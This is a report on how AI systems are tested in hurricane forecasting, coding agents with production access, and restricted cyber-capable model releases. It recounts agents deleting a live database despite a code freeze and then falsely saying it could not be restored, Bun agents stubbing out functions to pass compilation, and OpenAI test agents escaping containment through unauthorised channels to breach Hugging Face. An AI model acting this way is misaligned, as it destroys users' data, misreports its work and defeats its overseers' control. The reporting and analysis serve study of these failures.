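| Forecast | 24 hours | 48 hours | 72 hours | 120 hours |
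|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical formula | 88.8 | 191.0 | 293.5 | 428.8 |
| US physics model (GFS) | 46.0 | 78.9 | 128.6 | 362.3 |
| ECMWF physics model | 37.8 | 65.2 | 102.7 | 174.5 |
| Official forecast | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 168.5 |
| DeepMind model | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 |
| Number of forecasts compared | 170 | 135 | 103 | 59 |

At 48 hours, the DeepMind model's error was 41.4 nautical miles, 16% smaller than the official forecast's 49.2. At five days, the official forecast was slightly more accurate. In the eastern Pacific, the model was more accurate than the official forecast from two days onwards, and at five days its error was 87.3 nautical miles, compared with 111.9 for the official forecast.

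The machine-learning model had less of an advantage on storm strength. In the Atlantic, its wind forecasts were about as good as the official ones, with two-day errors of 12.3 and 13.1 knots respectively. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecasts were better at every lead time. ECMWF's physics model had a two-day Atlantic wind error of 24.3 knots, compared with 22.9 for the statistical formula, giving the physics model a skill score of −0.06. A new model could therefore beat a leading physics model on wind and still be of little use.

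The comparison resembles an operational test in two ways. Cangialosi and colleagues scored every model on the same forecasts, so skipping a difficult storm could not improve a model's score. They also scored the version of each model's forecast that a forecaster could have had in time. The centre issues its forecast three hours after the nominal starting time, and if a model finishes later, software adjusts the model's previous run to the storm's latest position.

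The evidence covers only one season and excludes the first two Atlantic storms, for which the DeepMind model was unavailable. The centre issues a forecast every six hours, so many of the 135 cases at 48 hours come from the same few storms. Forecasters could also consult the DeepMind model, so the official forecast is not independent of it.

### Forecasters' judgement in 2026

In 2026 the centre added the model to some of its consensus aids, which combine forecasts from several models. The official verification for 2026 is not yet available, and the previous one came out at the end of March. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) cites unofficial figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre, showing that up to 6 September the DeepMind model forecast storm tracks more accurately than all other publicly available models and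 the official forecast.

Physics models initially forecast that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model forecast a track to the western Florida Panhandle. The centre kept its forecast close to DeepMind's. Isaias came ashore near Destin, in the Panhandle, as a Category 2 hurricane, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026).

Forecasters cannot easily explain why the model was right. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told KJZZ that this "makes us a little uncomfortable". Dan Brown, who heads the centre's operations, said individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next, and that specialists have to decide which ones capture a storm best, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*. Their judgement is a safeguard only if they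 sometimes overrule the best model. If the official forecast follows that model more and more closely, a year of good scores will be weaker evidence that forecasters would notice a bad run.

### Why single forecasts miss records

GraphCast's training minimises squared error, which favours a forecast near the average of the possible outcomes when the weather is uncertain. Suppose a city has an equal chance of 36°C and 44°C, and its record is 42°C. A forecast of 40°C has a squared error of 16 in either case. A forecast of 44°C has an average squared error of (0 + 64)/2 = 32. Training therefore pushes the model towards 40°C, although that temperature will not occur and there is a 50% chance of a record.

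In a 2026 study in *Science Advances*, Zhang and colleagues tested AI and physics-based models on record-breaking temperatures and winds around the world. They found that the AI models underestimated how often records were broken and by how much, especially for heat, and that the physics-based models did better.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) argues that this and earlier studies mostly compared different kinds of forecast. A single run of a physics model shows one possible course of the weather and may reach 44°C. An AI model trained on squared error estimates the average of all possible courses, which is milder than the most extreme of them. Judging forecasts only on days when a heat record was broken also favours whichever model forecasts higher temperatures, because false alarms on other days are not counted.

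One comparison of ensemble forecasts covered heat over land worldwide in 2022. A record was defined as a temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and time of day. Depending on lead time, 39% to 45% of records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's physics ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for Google's WeatherNext 2. WeatherNext 2 also had a skill score of 0.24 relative to the physics ensemble for predicting, three days ahead, whether a record would be set. That score included days without records.

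Statistically correcting the physics ensemble cut its misses to between 9% and 16%, so part of the gap came from using its uncorrected output. But the corrected ensemble predicted records too often, and its skill was only 0.14.

Both findings can be right. A service that relied on a single forecast from an older AI model would probably warn too little about record heat, and a good AI ensemble largely solves that problem. But Wessel and colleagues tested only temperature, in one year and up to five days ahead, so their result does not address Zhang and colleagues' finding on wind.

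### Storm strength and sudden turns

In the 2025 hurricane season, AIFS predicted tracks better than ECMWF's physics model but showed no skill at predicting intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). Relying on it for intensity forecasts would therefore be dangerous.

Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026) found in *AIFS-TC* that maximum wind forecasts from the single-forecast version of AIFS were off by an average of 28.9 knots (54 km/h) across 70 storms worldwide in 2025, and were almost always too low. During rapid intensification, when winds rise by at least 30 knots in a day, the average error was 71.1 knots (132 km/h). With an error that large, a coastal town might prepare for a tropical storm when a major hurricane is approaching.

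The models predict hurricane winds that are too weak partly because their grid cells are too large to capture a storm's core. They are also trained on ERA5, which understates cyclone strength, as *TCBench* (2026) points out. A model could therefore reproduce ERA5 perfectly and still predict winds that are too weak.

Allen and colleagues trained a correction on forecasts from 2016 to 2024 and tested it on 2025. It cut the overall error to 10.8 knots and the error during rapid intensification to 20.9 knots, about the same as the official forecasts' 20.1. Both the corrected and official forecasts still predicted winds almost 20 knots too weak during rapid intensification. The correction has passed only the first stage of testing, on a past year, and has not yet been tested in a live season.

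*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) reports that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast position better than ECMWF's physics ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but its peak winds were too weak. The physics ensemble's peak winds stayed within 10% of the reference data. Kate Musgrave of Colorado State University told KIOS that Google's hurricane forecasts handle intensity well because the company added records of how past hurricanes developed.

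Average track scores can also hide failures on rare storms, such as typhoons that turn suddenly and leave people the least time to change their plans. Pangu-Weather, an earlier Chinese AI model, beat physics models on typhoon tracks overall between 2020 and 2024 but did worse on sudden-turning typhoons, according to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025).

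### What other fields lack

Parallel running works unusually well for weather because a forecast does not change the weather, so forecasters can score two models on the same storm. A military strike or a medical treatment changes the outcome, so nobody can observe what would have happened if the other recommendation had been followed. Penda could compare groups of patients, but only by hiding some of the model's warnings from clinicians.

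Forecasters can also find out quickly and at little cost whether a forecast was right, because weather stations, satellites and aircraft collect the observations anyway. A clinic has to contact its patients again to learn their outcomes, and after an air strike the attacker may never learn who was in the building. Software firms can check results more easily than either, since automated tests can run within minutes, and engineers can often restore the previous version. But a program that changes a live database has an effect before anyone evaluates its work.

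Weather data and forecasts are also open enough for outsiders to check developers' claims. Franklin could publish his own scores, and Wessel and colleagues could challenge a published finding with the same kind of data. Hospitals must protect patients' privacy and armies keep their targets secret, though either could let an independent body see the results.

Finally, forecasters knew how good the old method was before the new one arrived. The Hurricane Center has decades of records of its own errors. Medicine has guidelines, but expert reviewers can disagree about what counts as an error, as Penda's did. For targeting, there is no public record of how often human staff chose the wrong building before Maven, so the public could not compare even an honest error rate for the new system with the earlier rate.

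Even weather services lose much of this advantage with the rarest events. In Allen and colleagues' comparison with the official forecasts, all the Category 5 cases came from two storms. A service can use thousands of forecasts to establish that a model is reliable on ordinary days, but it may wait years for enough extreme storms to judge the model on those.

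## Coding agents with access to production systems

Automated tests and saved versions protect software firms less when a coding agent has permission to change live systems directly. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database, and that December an Amazon agent contributed to an outage at the company's cloud division, AWS. By contrast, when agents rewrote the widely used program Bun in May 2026, an existing test suite caught many of their mistakes before release.

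### From suggestions to live changes

The first AI coding assistants suggested the next few lines of code as a programmer typed, and the suggestions had no effect until the programmer accepted them and ran the program. A coding agent reads and edits files, runs commands, and uses the results to choose its next step.

Replit started as a website where beginners could run code without installing anything. Its agent now designs, writes, tests, deploys and hosts an application from a typed description, according to Platformer. Albergotti (2025) writes in *An AI coding company on how computers as we know it will change* that the agent shifted the company's focus from software developers to people who know very little about coding. These customers may gain the most from an agent but are the least likely to recognise a dangerous command.

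Engineers call the live systems and data that customers rely on "production". They normally write and test code in a separate development copy, where a mistake affects nobody else. The damage an agent can do depends mainly on what it has permission to change.

| Permission | What a mistake can reach | Usual protection |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest code | Nothing until someone accepts it | The programmer |
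| Edit files and run commands in development | The development copy | Tests and saved versions |
| Merge changes into the shared code | Colleagues' work and the next release | Automated tests and a reviewer |
| Publish a new version | Customers | Gradual release and a way back to the old version |
| Change live data or servers | Customers, immediately | Backups and a second person's approval |

An agent often works through the account of the person who started it. If that account can delete a live database, the agent can too, even if its task is to correct a spelling mistake on a web page. The user can tell the agent to leave the database alone, but a model does not always follow instructions. Removing the permission is safer because the database then rejects the command even if the agent sends it.

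### Fifty steps at 99% reliability

Long tasks give an agent many chances to make a mistake. If each step is correct with probability p, and the steps are independent, the chance that all n steps are correct is:

P(no mistakes) = pⁿ

If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 50-step task without a mistake about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). To complete 99% of such tasks without a mistake, it could make only about one error in 5,000 steps.

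Real steps are seldom independent. An agent that misunderstands a task at the start may get most of the later steps wrong too. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right on average, in tasks of 50 steps each. It completes 99% of tasks without a mistake if all its mistakes fall in one task out of every 100, but only 50% if no task contains more than one mistake. A buyer who knows only the average per step cannot tell where in that range the agent falls.

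The formula also treats every mistake as final, although an agent can often read an error message and try again. If tests catch nine mistakes in ten and the agent corrects them, the remaining error rate is 0.1% per step, and about 95% of 50-step tasks succeed. But a test that runs after the agent has deleted live data can't prevent the loss, so steps like this must be checked beforehand.

### Replit's deletion of a live database

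Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for business-software companies. He had spent nine days building an application with Replit's agent when the agent deleted the production database, which held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,190 company profiles.

According to SaaStr's account of the incident, the agent could change production data during development because the application used one database for both. Lemkin's team had not realised this. They had also declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the system, and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. Nothing in the software enforced the freeze, and SaaStr says Replit's design made enforcement impossible.

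The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. This was false, and he recovered it manually, according to Fortune (2025). If he had believed the agent, its answer could have done more lasting harm than the deletion. SaaStr notes that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked" when database queries came back empty. This is weak evidence of why it deleted the data, because a model generates such explanations afterwards, in the same way that it generated the wrong answer about restoring the data.

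Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and wrote that this was "unacceptable and should never be possible", NDTV reported. He offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation. Replit also began to separate development databases from production ones, improved its restore function and announced a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

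According to Replit's documentation, the agent now cannot modify the production database and can only read a copy of it. When a user publishes a new version, Replit flags database changes that could remove data, offers a test on a temporary copy of production, and waits for approval. These safeguards would probably have prevented Lemkin's loss, but they took time to reach every user. Some older applications that users had copied from one another still shared a database until Replit shut those databases down on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after the incident.

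The person approving the change is now the weak point. If the agent renames a column in the development database, the user has to confirm at publication that it is a rename, or Replit deletes the data in the old column. A professional developer would probably understand the question, but many of Replit's customers chose the product because they don't develop software professionally.

### Amazon's Kiro agent

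In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon engineers had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, fix a problem by itself in mid-December, causing a 13-hour interruption. The agent's solution was to "delete and recreate" a system that customers used, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* says the Financial Times relied on four unnamed people and that Amazon never published its internal report.

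Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption was limited to one of the company's 39 regions and affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS. Amazon received no customer enquiries about it. The company called the interruption brief but did not say how long it lasted or how engineers restored the service.

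Kiro normally asks for permission before it acts. Amazon said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", according to the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. No rule required a second engineer to approve access to production. After the incident, Amazon made peer review mandatory for such access and added other safeguards that it did not describe.

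Amazon is right that an engineer with the same permissions could have caused the same outage by hand, but its explanation covers only why the deletion was possible, not why Kiro chose such a drastic repair or whether an experienced engineer would have done the same. These questions matter less to someone who uses agents only for small, reversible repairs. A company that plans to let agents run servers also needs to know how often they choose to delete something, and Amazon has not published figures on this.

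Three employees told the Financial Times that another Amazon tool, Q Developer, had been involved in an earlier outage, but Amazon called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". Outsiders cannot resolve the disagreement without the internal report.

Amazon's management had also set a goal for 80% of developers to use AI coding tools every week and was tracking adoption, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. No public evidence shows that this goal influenced the December decision, but the goal gave engineers a reason to hand work to an agent before the company required a second person to review production access.

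### The port of Bun

Bun is a program that runs and packages software written in JavaScript, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Anthropic bought it in December 2025 and uses it in its coding agent, Claude Code. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, which catches many memory errors before a program can run. He estimated three engineers would need about a year.

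Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to rewrite Bun in Rust over 11 days, from 3 to 14 May 2026, according to his *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. The work would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

Sumner began with a written guide to translating the code and a trial on three of the 1,448 files. For each change, one copy of Claude wrote the code and two others looked for faults. The reviewers saw only the change, not the author's reasoning, and were instructed to assume it was wrong. Another copy then made the corrections.

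Within about two minutes of starting the full run, the agents were using version-control commands that interfered with one another's unfinished work. Sumner solved this by instructing them to stop using those commands. Later, when he asked them to make the program compile, they replaced some faulty functions with empty ones that caused no compiler errors but did nothing. He told the reviewers to reject such workarounds.

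Some of Bun's tests open thousands of processes or fill the disk. Sumner decided he needed "stronger isolation than 'please'" for these, so he had the operating system limit how much memory and processing power each test could use. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times, but it was a development machine and no Bun user lost anything.

### What Bun's test suite did and did not show

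Bun already had more than 60,000 tests, containing nearly 1.4 million checks on one version of Linux. They were written in TypeScript, so Sumner could run the same tests on the Zig and Rust versions. In the first full run on the project's test servers, 972 test files failed, and two days later 23 did. Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, after checking that the agents had not skipped any.

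This is strong evidence that the new version behaves like the old one in the situations the tests cover. A human reviewer could not have established this by reading a million new lines, although Sumner read many of them alongside the originals.

The tests still missed 19 known regressions, or things that worked before the port and failed after it. All have since been fixed. In one, an instruction that ran in every Zig build ran only in Rust's debugging builds, so a feature worked for developers but failed in the released version. In another, the agents left a temporary number in the code, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit, but apparently no test did.

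Bun could also pass the suite and still contain older faults. Sumner lists 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes, and the Zig version had presumably passed the same tests. After the merge, his team added 11 rounds of automated security review and continuous tests that feed random input to parts of the program. About 100 billion runs of these tests led to about 15 proposed fixes.

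After merging the code, Bun first offered the Rust version as a "canary", an early release for users willing to report faults, and kept the last Zig version as the stable release. Staged release limits how many people a fault can reach. It works well for programs that users can replace with the previous version, but less well for databases, because reinstalling the old version does not restore records that the new one deleted.

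Some users received the early version of Bun without volunteering, because Claude Code included it from 17 June. Sumner says that startup was 10% faster on Linux and "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) found an unreleased Bun version number in his copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim that Anthropic had shipped it but doesn't show how often the program failed. Sumner works for Anthropic, which sells the model he used, so an independent comparison of crash rates would be more convincing than his impression.

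### What coding benchmarks leave out

SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known coding benchmark, gives a model a real bug report and the program's code, then runs tests on the model's repair. It has 500 problems. OpenAI audited 138 that models often failed and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct repairs. That is about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, and said the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

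Faulty tests lower a capable model's score, while memorised answers raise it, so a score gives neither a minimum nor a maximum for what the model can do on new code.

This benchmark scores only the repair an agent writes, so even a flawless version would have given little warning of the incidents at Replit and Amazon. In both, the agent took destructive actions on live systems, and neither agent is known to have written a faulty repair. A deployer could test for such actions separately by giving the agent a realistic copy of production that contains a tempting but destructive shortcut, and counting how often the agent takes the shortcut.

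### More code, less human review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which developers completed isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI, and one study in which experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with it. The paper's own study followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told staff to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests (proposals to change the shared code).

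Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. To separate the effect of AI from other changes, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. In their preferred estimate, AI increased output by a factor of 1.46. Only about 12% of that increase came when developers started using the tools, and the rest came as they used them more.

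The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use AI, and those with more work may have used it more. Two other statistical methods gave average gains from adoption of about 14% and 18%. Neither result was significant at the 5% level, although these methods may understate a gain that grows over time. The company paid for unlimited use, so He and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

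The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of 1.5. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. If the volume and review figures start at about the same time, roughly nine times as many pull requests went without human review (3.1 × 32% / 11%).

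Quality did not visibly collapse, as engineers reversed about the same share of changes as before and fixes soon after a merge did not become unusually common. But these measures miss outages, faults that nobody has noticed yet, and code that will be hard to maintain. The reversal rate is also a poor warning of rare disasters, since deleting one database would hardly change it.

Public software projects show a similar but less consistent pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without an explicit review, and that contributors with little ownership of the code got approval faster than core members. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers AI projects at 224 organisations, found that the review rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-written changes than for other changes.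 The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so it may come mainly from a few very active accounts.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, without a corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*. Some of the extra code may improve existing products in ways that aren't measured by releases or downloads. But before a release, people also have to decide what to build, test it and agree that it is ready, and agents that write code faster do not necessarily speed up those steps. A company could remove this delay by letting agents approve and publish their own changes, but it would then depend entirely on its tests, permissions and backups to contain a mistake.

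## Cyber-capable models: restricted release and tests that reached real systems

A model that can repair a large program can usually also find the flaws that attackers would exploit. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each decided that a new model was too good at finding such flaws for an ordinary release. Both chose staged access, in which a developer gives the full capability first to selected users, mostly people who protect important systems, and later to others. These early users are supposed to fix their own software before attackers have a similar model, whereas Bun's early users helped find faults in Bun itself.

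Staged access restricts what customers can do with a model, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during one of OpenAI's own tests, with no customer involved.

### Claude Mythos Preview goes to selected defenders

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, along with Project Glasswing, a programme for giving the model to defenders. In the preceding weeks the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers. Every major operating system and web browser had some of them, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old.

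The eleven launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and offered up to $100 million in free use. Its terms allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity.

Anthropic restricted the model's release based on its own judgement of the test results. Its *System Card* (2026), which reports those tests, states that the restriction does not stem from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules on dangerous capabilities. The model solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a public benchmark, in each of ten attempts, so the benchmark could no longer show how capable it was. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks that involve reproducing known flaws in real software, it succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6.

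In external tests, the model completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. But it failed in a simulation of industrial equipment and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date test environment.

Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but it gave its partners nearly full access. Its software flagged possible misuse but did not block any requests, because a defender checking a flaw and an attacker exploiting it may ask for the same thing. Anthropic therefore had to rely on choosing trustworthy partners and noticing if a partner, or someone using a partner's stolen login, misused the model.

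Later that spring Anthropic released its next model to the general public as Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that block high-risk work in cybersecurity and biology. The company gave a small number of trusted partners the same model without the relevant safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5.

### The threshold for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the model can, without human help, find zero-day flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems and develop working exploits (attacks that use those flaws). The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

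In August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this rating for its next model, Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September, the first time the company had given it to any model.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into exploits. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, but its score fell to 39%, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze. OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and built working exploits.

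*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the outside firm Irregular, reached a slightly milder conclusion. It found that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The two results may differ because the testers understood "hardened" differently. Both of OpenAI's conditions use the word, so a developer has considerable freedom in deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold.

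| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the restriction | Anthropic's judgement of its test results | OpenAI's Critical threshold |
| What the public received | Nothing | The model, with advanced cyber functions blocked |
| Who received the full capability first | About 50 organisations | A small group of testers |
| Who came next | More than 200 companies and governments by June | Defenders approved under OpenAI's Daybreak programme |

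OpenAI has to block dangerous requests from Astra's public users without making the model useless for ordinary programming. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other software has to catch the remaining 8.5%. These safeguards also stop some legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned they may interrupt long tasks unrelated to security.

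Daybreak has two tiers. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), the Blue tier removes some of the safeguards from a general model, while the Red tier offers models that OpenAI trained specifically for security work. On 5 November, Red customers began receiving GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra. Companies must pass a review of their security practices, and individual researchers need an invitation, according to Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber*.

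### What the UK AI Security Institute measured

The best public evidence from outside the companies comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that has tested models' cyber skills since 2023. It uses capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model has to break into a small system and retrieve hidden text, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model has to carry out a whole attack.

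The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The main test range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It did not finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial systems.

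Three successes in ten attempts are statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Even a modest rate matters if an attacker can try again, because five independent attempts with a 30% chance each give an 83% chance of at least one success. But on a real network, the first failure might alert someone who then blocks the attacker. AISI's ranges had no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so the institute concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. The institute also expected the model to do better with more computing power than the tests allowed.

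Anthropic's lead was short. AISI soon tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 71.4% on expert tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview (Digital Watch, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). The Decoder notes that this gap is within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 also finished the main range in two of ten attempts. By mid-May, a newer version of Mythos had finished it in six attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

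In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February, it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

By 22 May, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. These figures come from the programme's first progress report, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026).

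Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of its findings as serious. People, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed that 1,587 (91%) were real flaws but rated only 1,094 (62%) as serious. The model was good at finding flaws but less reliable at judging how serious they were, which matters to volunteers who have time to fix only a few.

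Repair was much slower. Of 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers, 75 (14%) had been fixed. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counts 97 fixes for 1,596 reported flaws of all severities, about 6%. Anthropic's count was early, since maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and it probably missed some unannounced fixes. Even so, Mozilla could assign paid engineers to its 271 flaws, while many of the open-source maintainers are volunteers who were already overloaded. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

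In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the launch "a fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, because attackers could use them, but that reason is weaker once a fix is available. After five months, the security company VulnCheck compared Anthropic's public list of findings with other records. It considered such tools very valuable but found many discrepancies in the data, and noted that Anthropic had updated the list in bulk only twice.

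Public agencies have since supplied some independent evidence, though their numbers are small compared with Anthropic's. The European Union's cybersecurity agency and its partner CERT-EU used several leading models to review 27 software projects. Maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws and confirmed 95% of them, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. Poland's computer emergency team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in widely used router software, and checked that the manufacturer's fixes stopped the attacks it had observed.

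OpenAI's claims for GPT-6 Cyber are larger and less clear. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays two accounts of the model's work on Linux. In one, the model developed exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, all of which now have fixes. In the other, OpenAI spent $1.2 million preparing patches for 948 "potential issues". Potential issues are not the same as confirmed vulnerabilities, as the open-source figures from Glasswing show.

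### Who gets the head start

Supporters of restricted access argue that comparable models will spread anyway, so defenders should use the time until then. Mozilla's repairs support this argument. People outside the chosen partners also benefit, since a repair to a browser or operating system protects everyone who installs it.

GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview in tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI) within about five weeks of the April announcement, well short of the usual 90 days for repairing a flaw. But a rival developer can restrict its model too, so defenders can keep their advantage until an equally capable open-weight model appears, which anyone can use. They could probably count on having months before that happened, but not years. In 2025, open-weight models were six to ten months behind the leading models in AISI's cyber tests. By July 2026 the gap had narrowed, though AISI cautioned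 that this did not predict whether open-weight models would match the latest jump in capability.

The main objection is that a private company decides who is protected first. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Large software suppliers were an obvious first choice because many other organisations depend on their products. But a hospital or water company with specialised software gains little from repairs to Firefox and may need to examine its own software.

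The October 2026 rules for Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* give the company wide discretion. Individuals can apply only for the lowest of three tiers. Anthropic is more cautious with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and it can narrow or withdraw access later. Some researchers complain that similar limits in OpenAI's programme put them at a disadvantage against attackers who remove the safeguards from an open-weight model.

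By then the developers were no longer choosing users entirely alone. Anthropic reviews every new applicant for its highest tier together with the US government. In June OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a limited group at the government's request and told officials who was in it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). The only public authority this adds is American, so a power company in Kenya would depend on the judgement of US officials as well as Anthropic's. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to do such work.

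Restricting access at first still seems better justified than releasing everything, because attackers could use new flaws much faster than maintainers were fixing them. That gap is a weaker reason to let the developer write the admission rules. Somebody has to select the first users, but publishing the criteria and letting applicants appeal to someone outside the company would delay defenders very little.

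### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, disclosed that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It had reported the attack to the police without knowing who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own agents had carried out the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

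OpenAI had been testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cyber-attack skills. The main one was an internal-only research model, run with reduced safeguards so that the test could measure its full ability. The agents were supposed to stay inside a closed environment, but according to OpenAI's later summary, they communicated through unauthorised channels, gained access to the internet and entered other organisations' systems.

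| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents communicate with one another in unexpected ways inside OpenAI's test environment |
| Early July | Agents compromise a shared internal service and cause an outage |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI identifies its models as the source |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports |

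Hugging Face found out about the attack before OpenAI had traced it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already missed or failed to act on several warning signs, and that the agents also got into other third parties' environments. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

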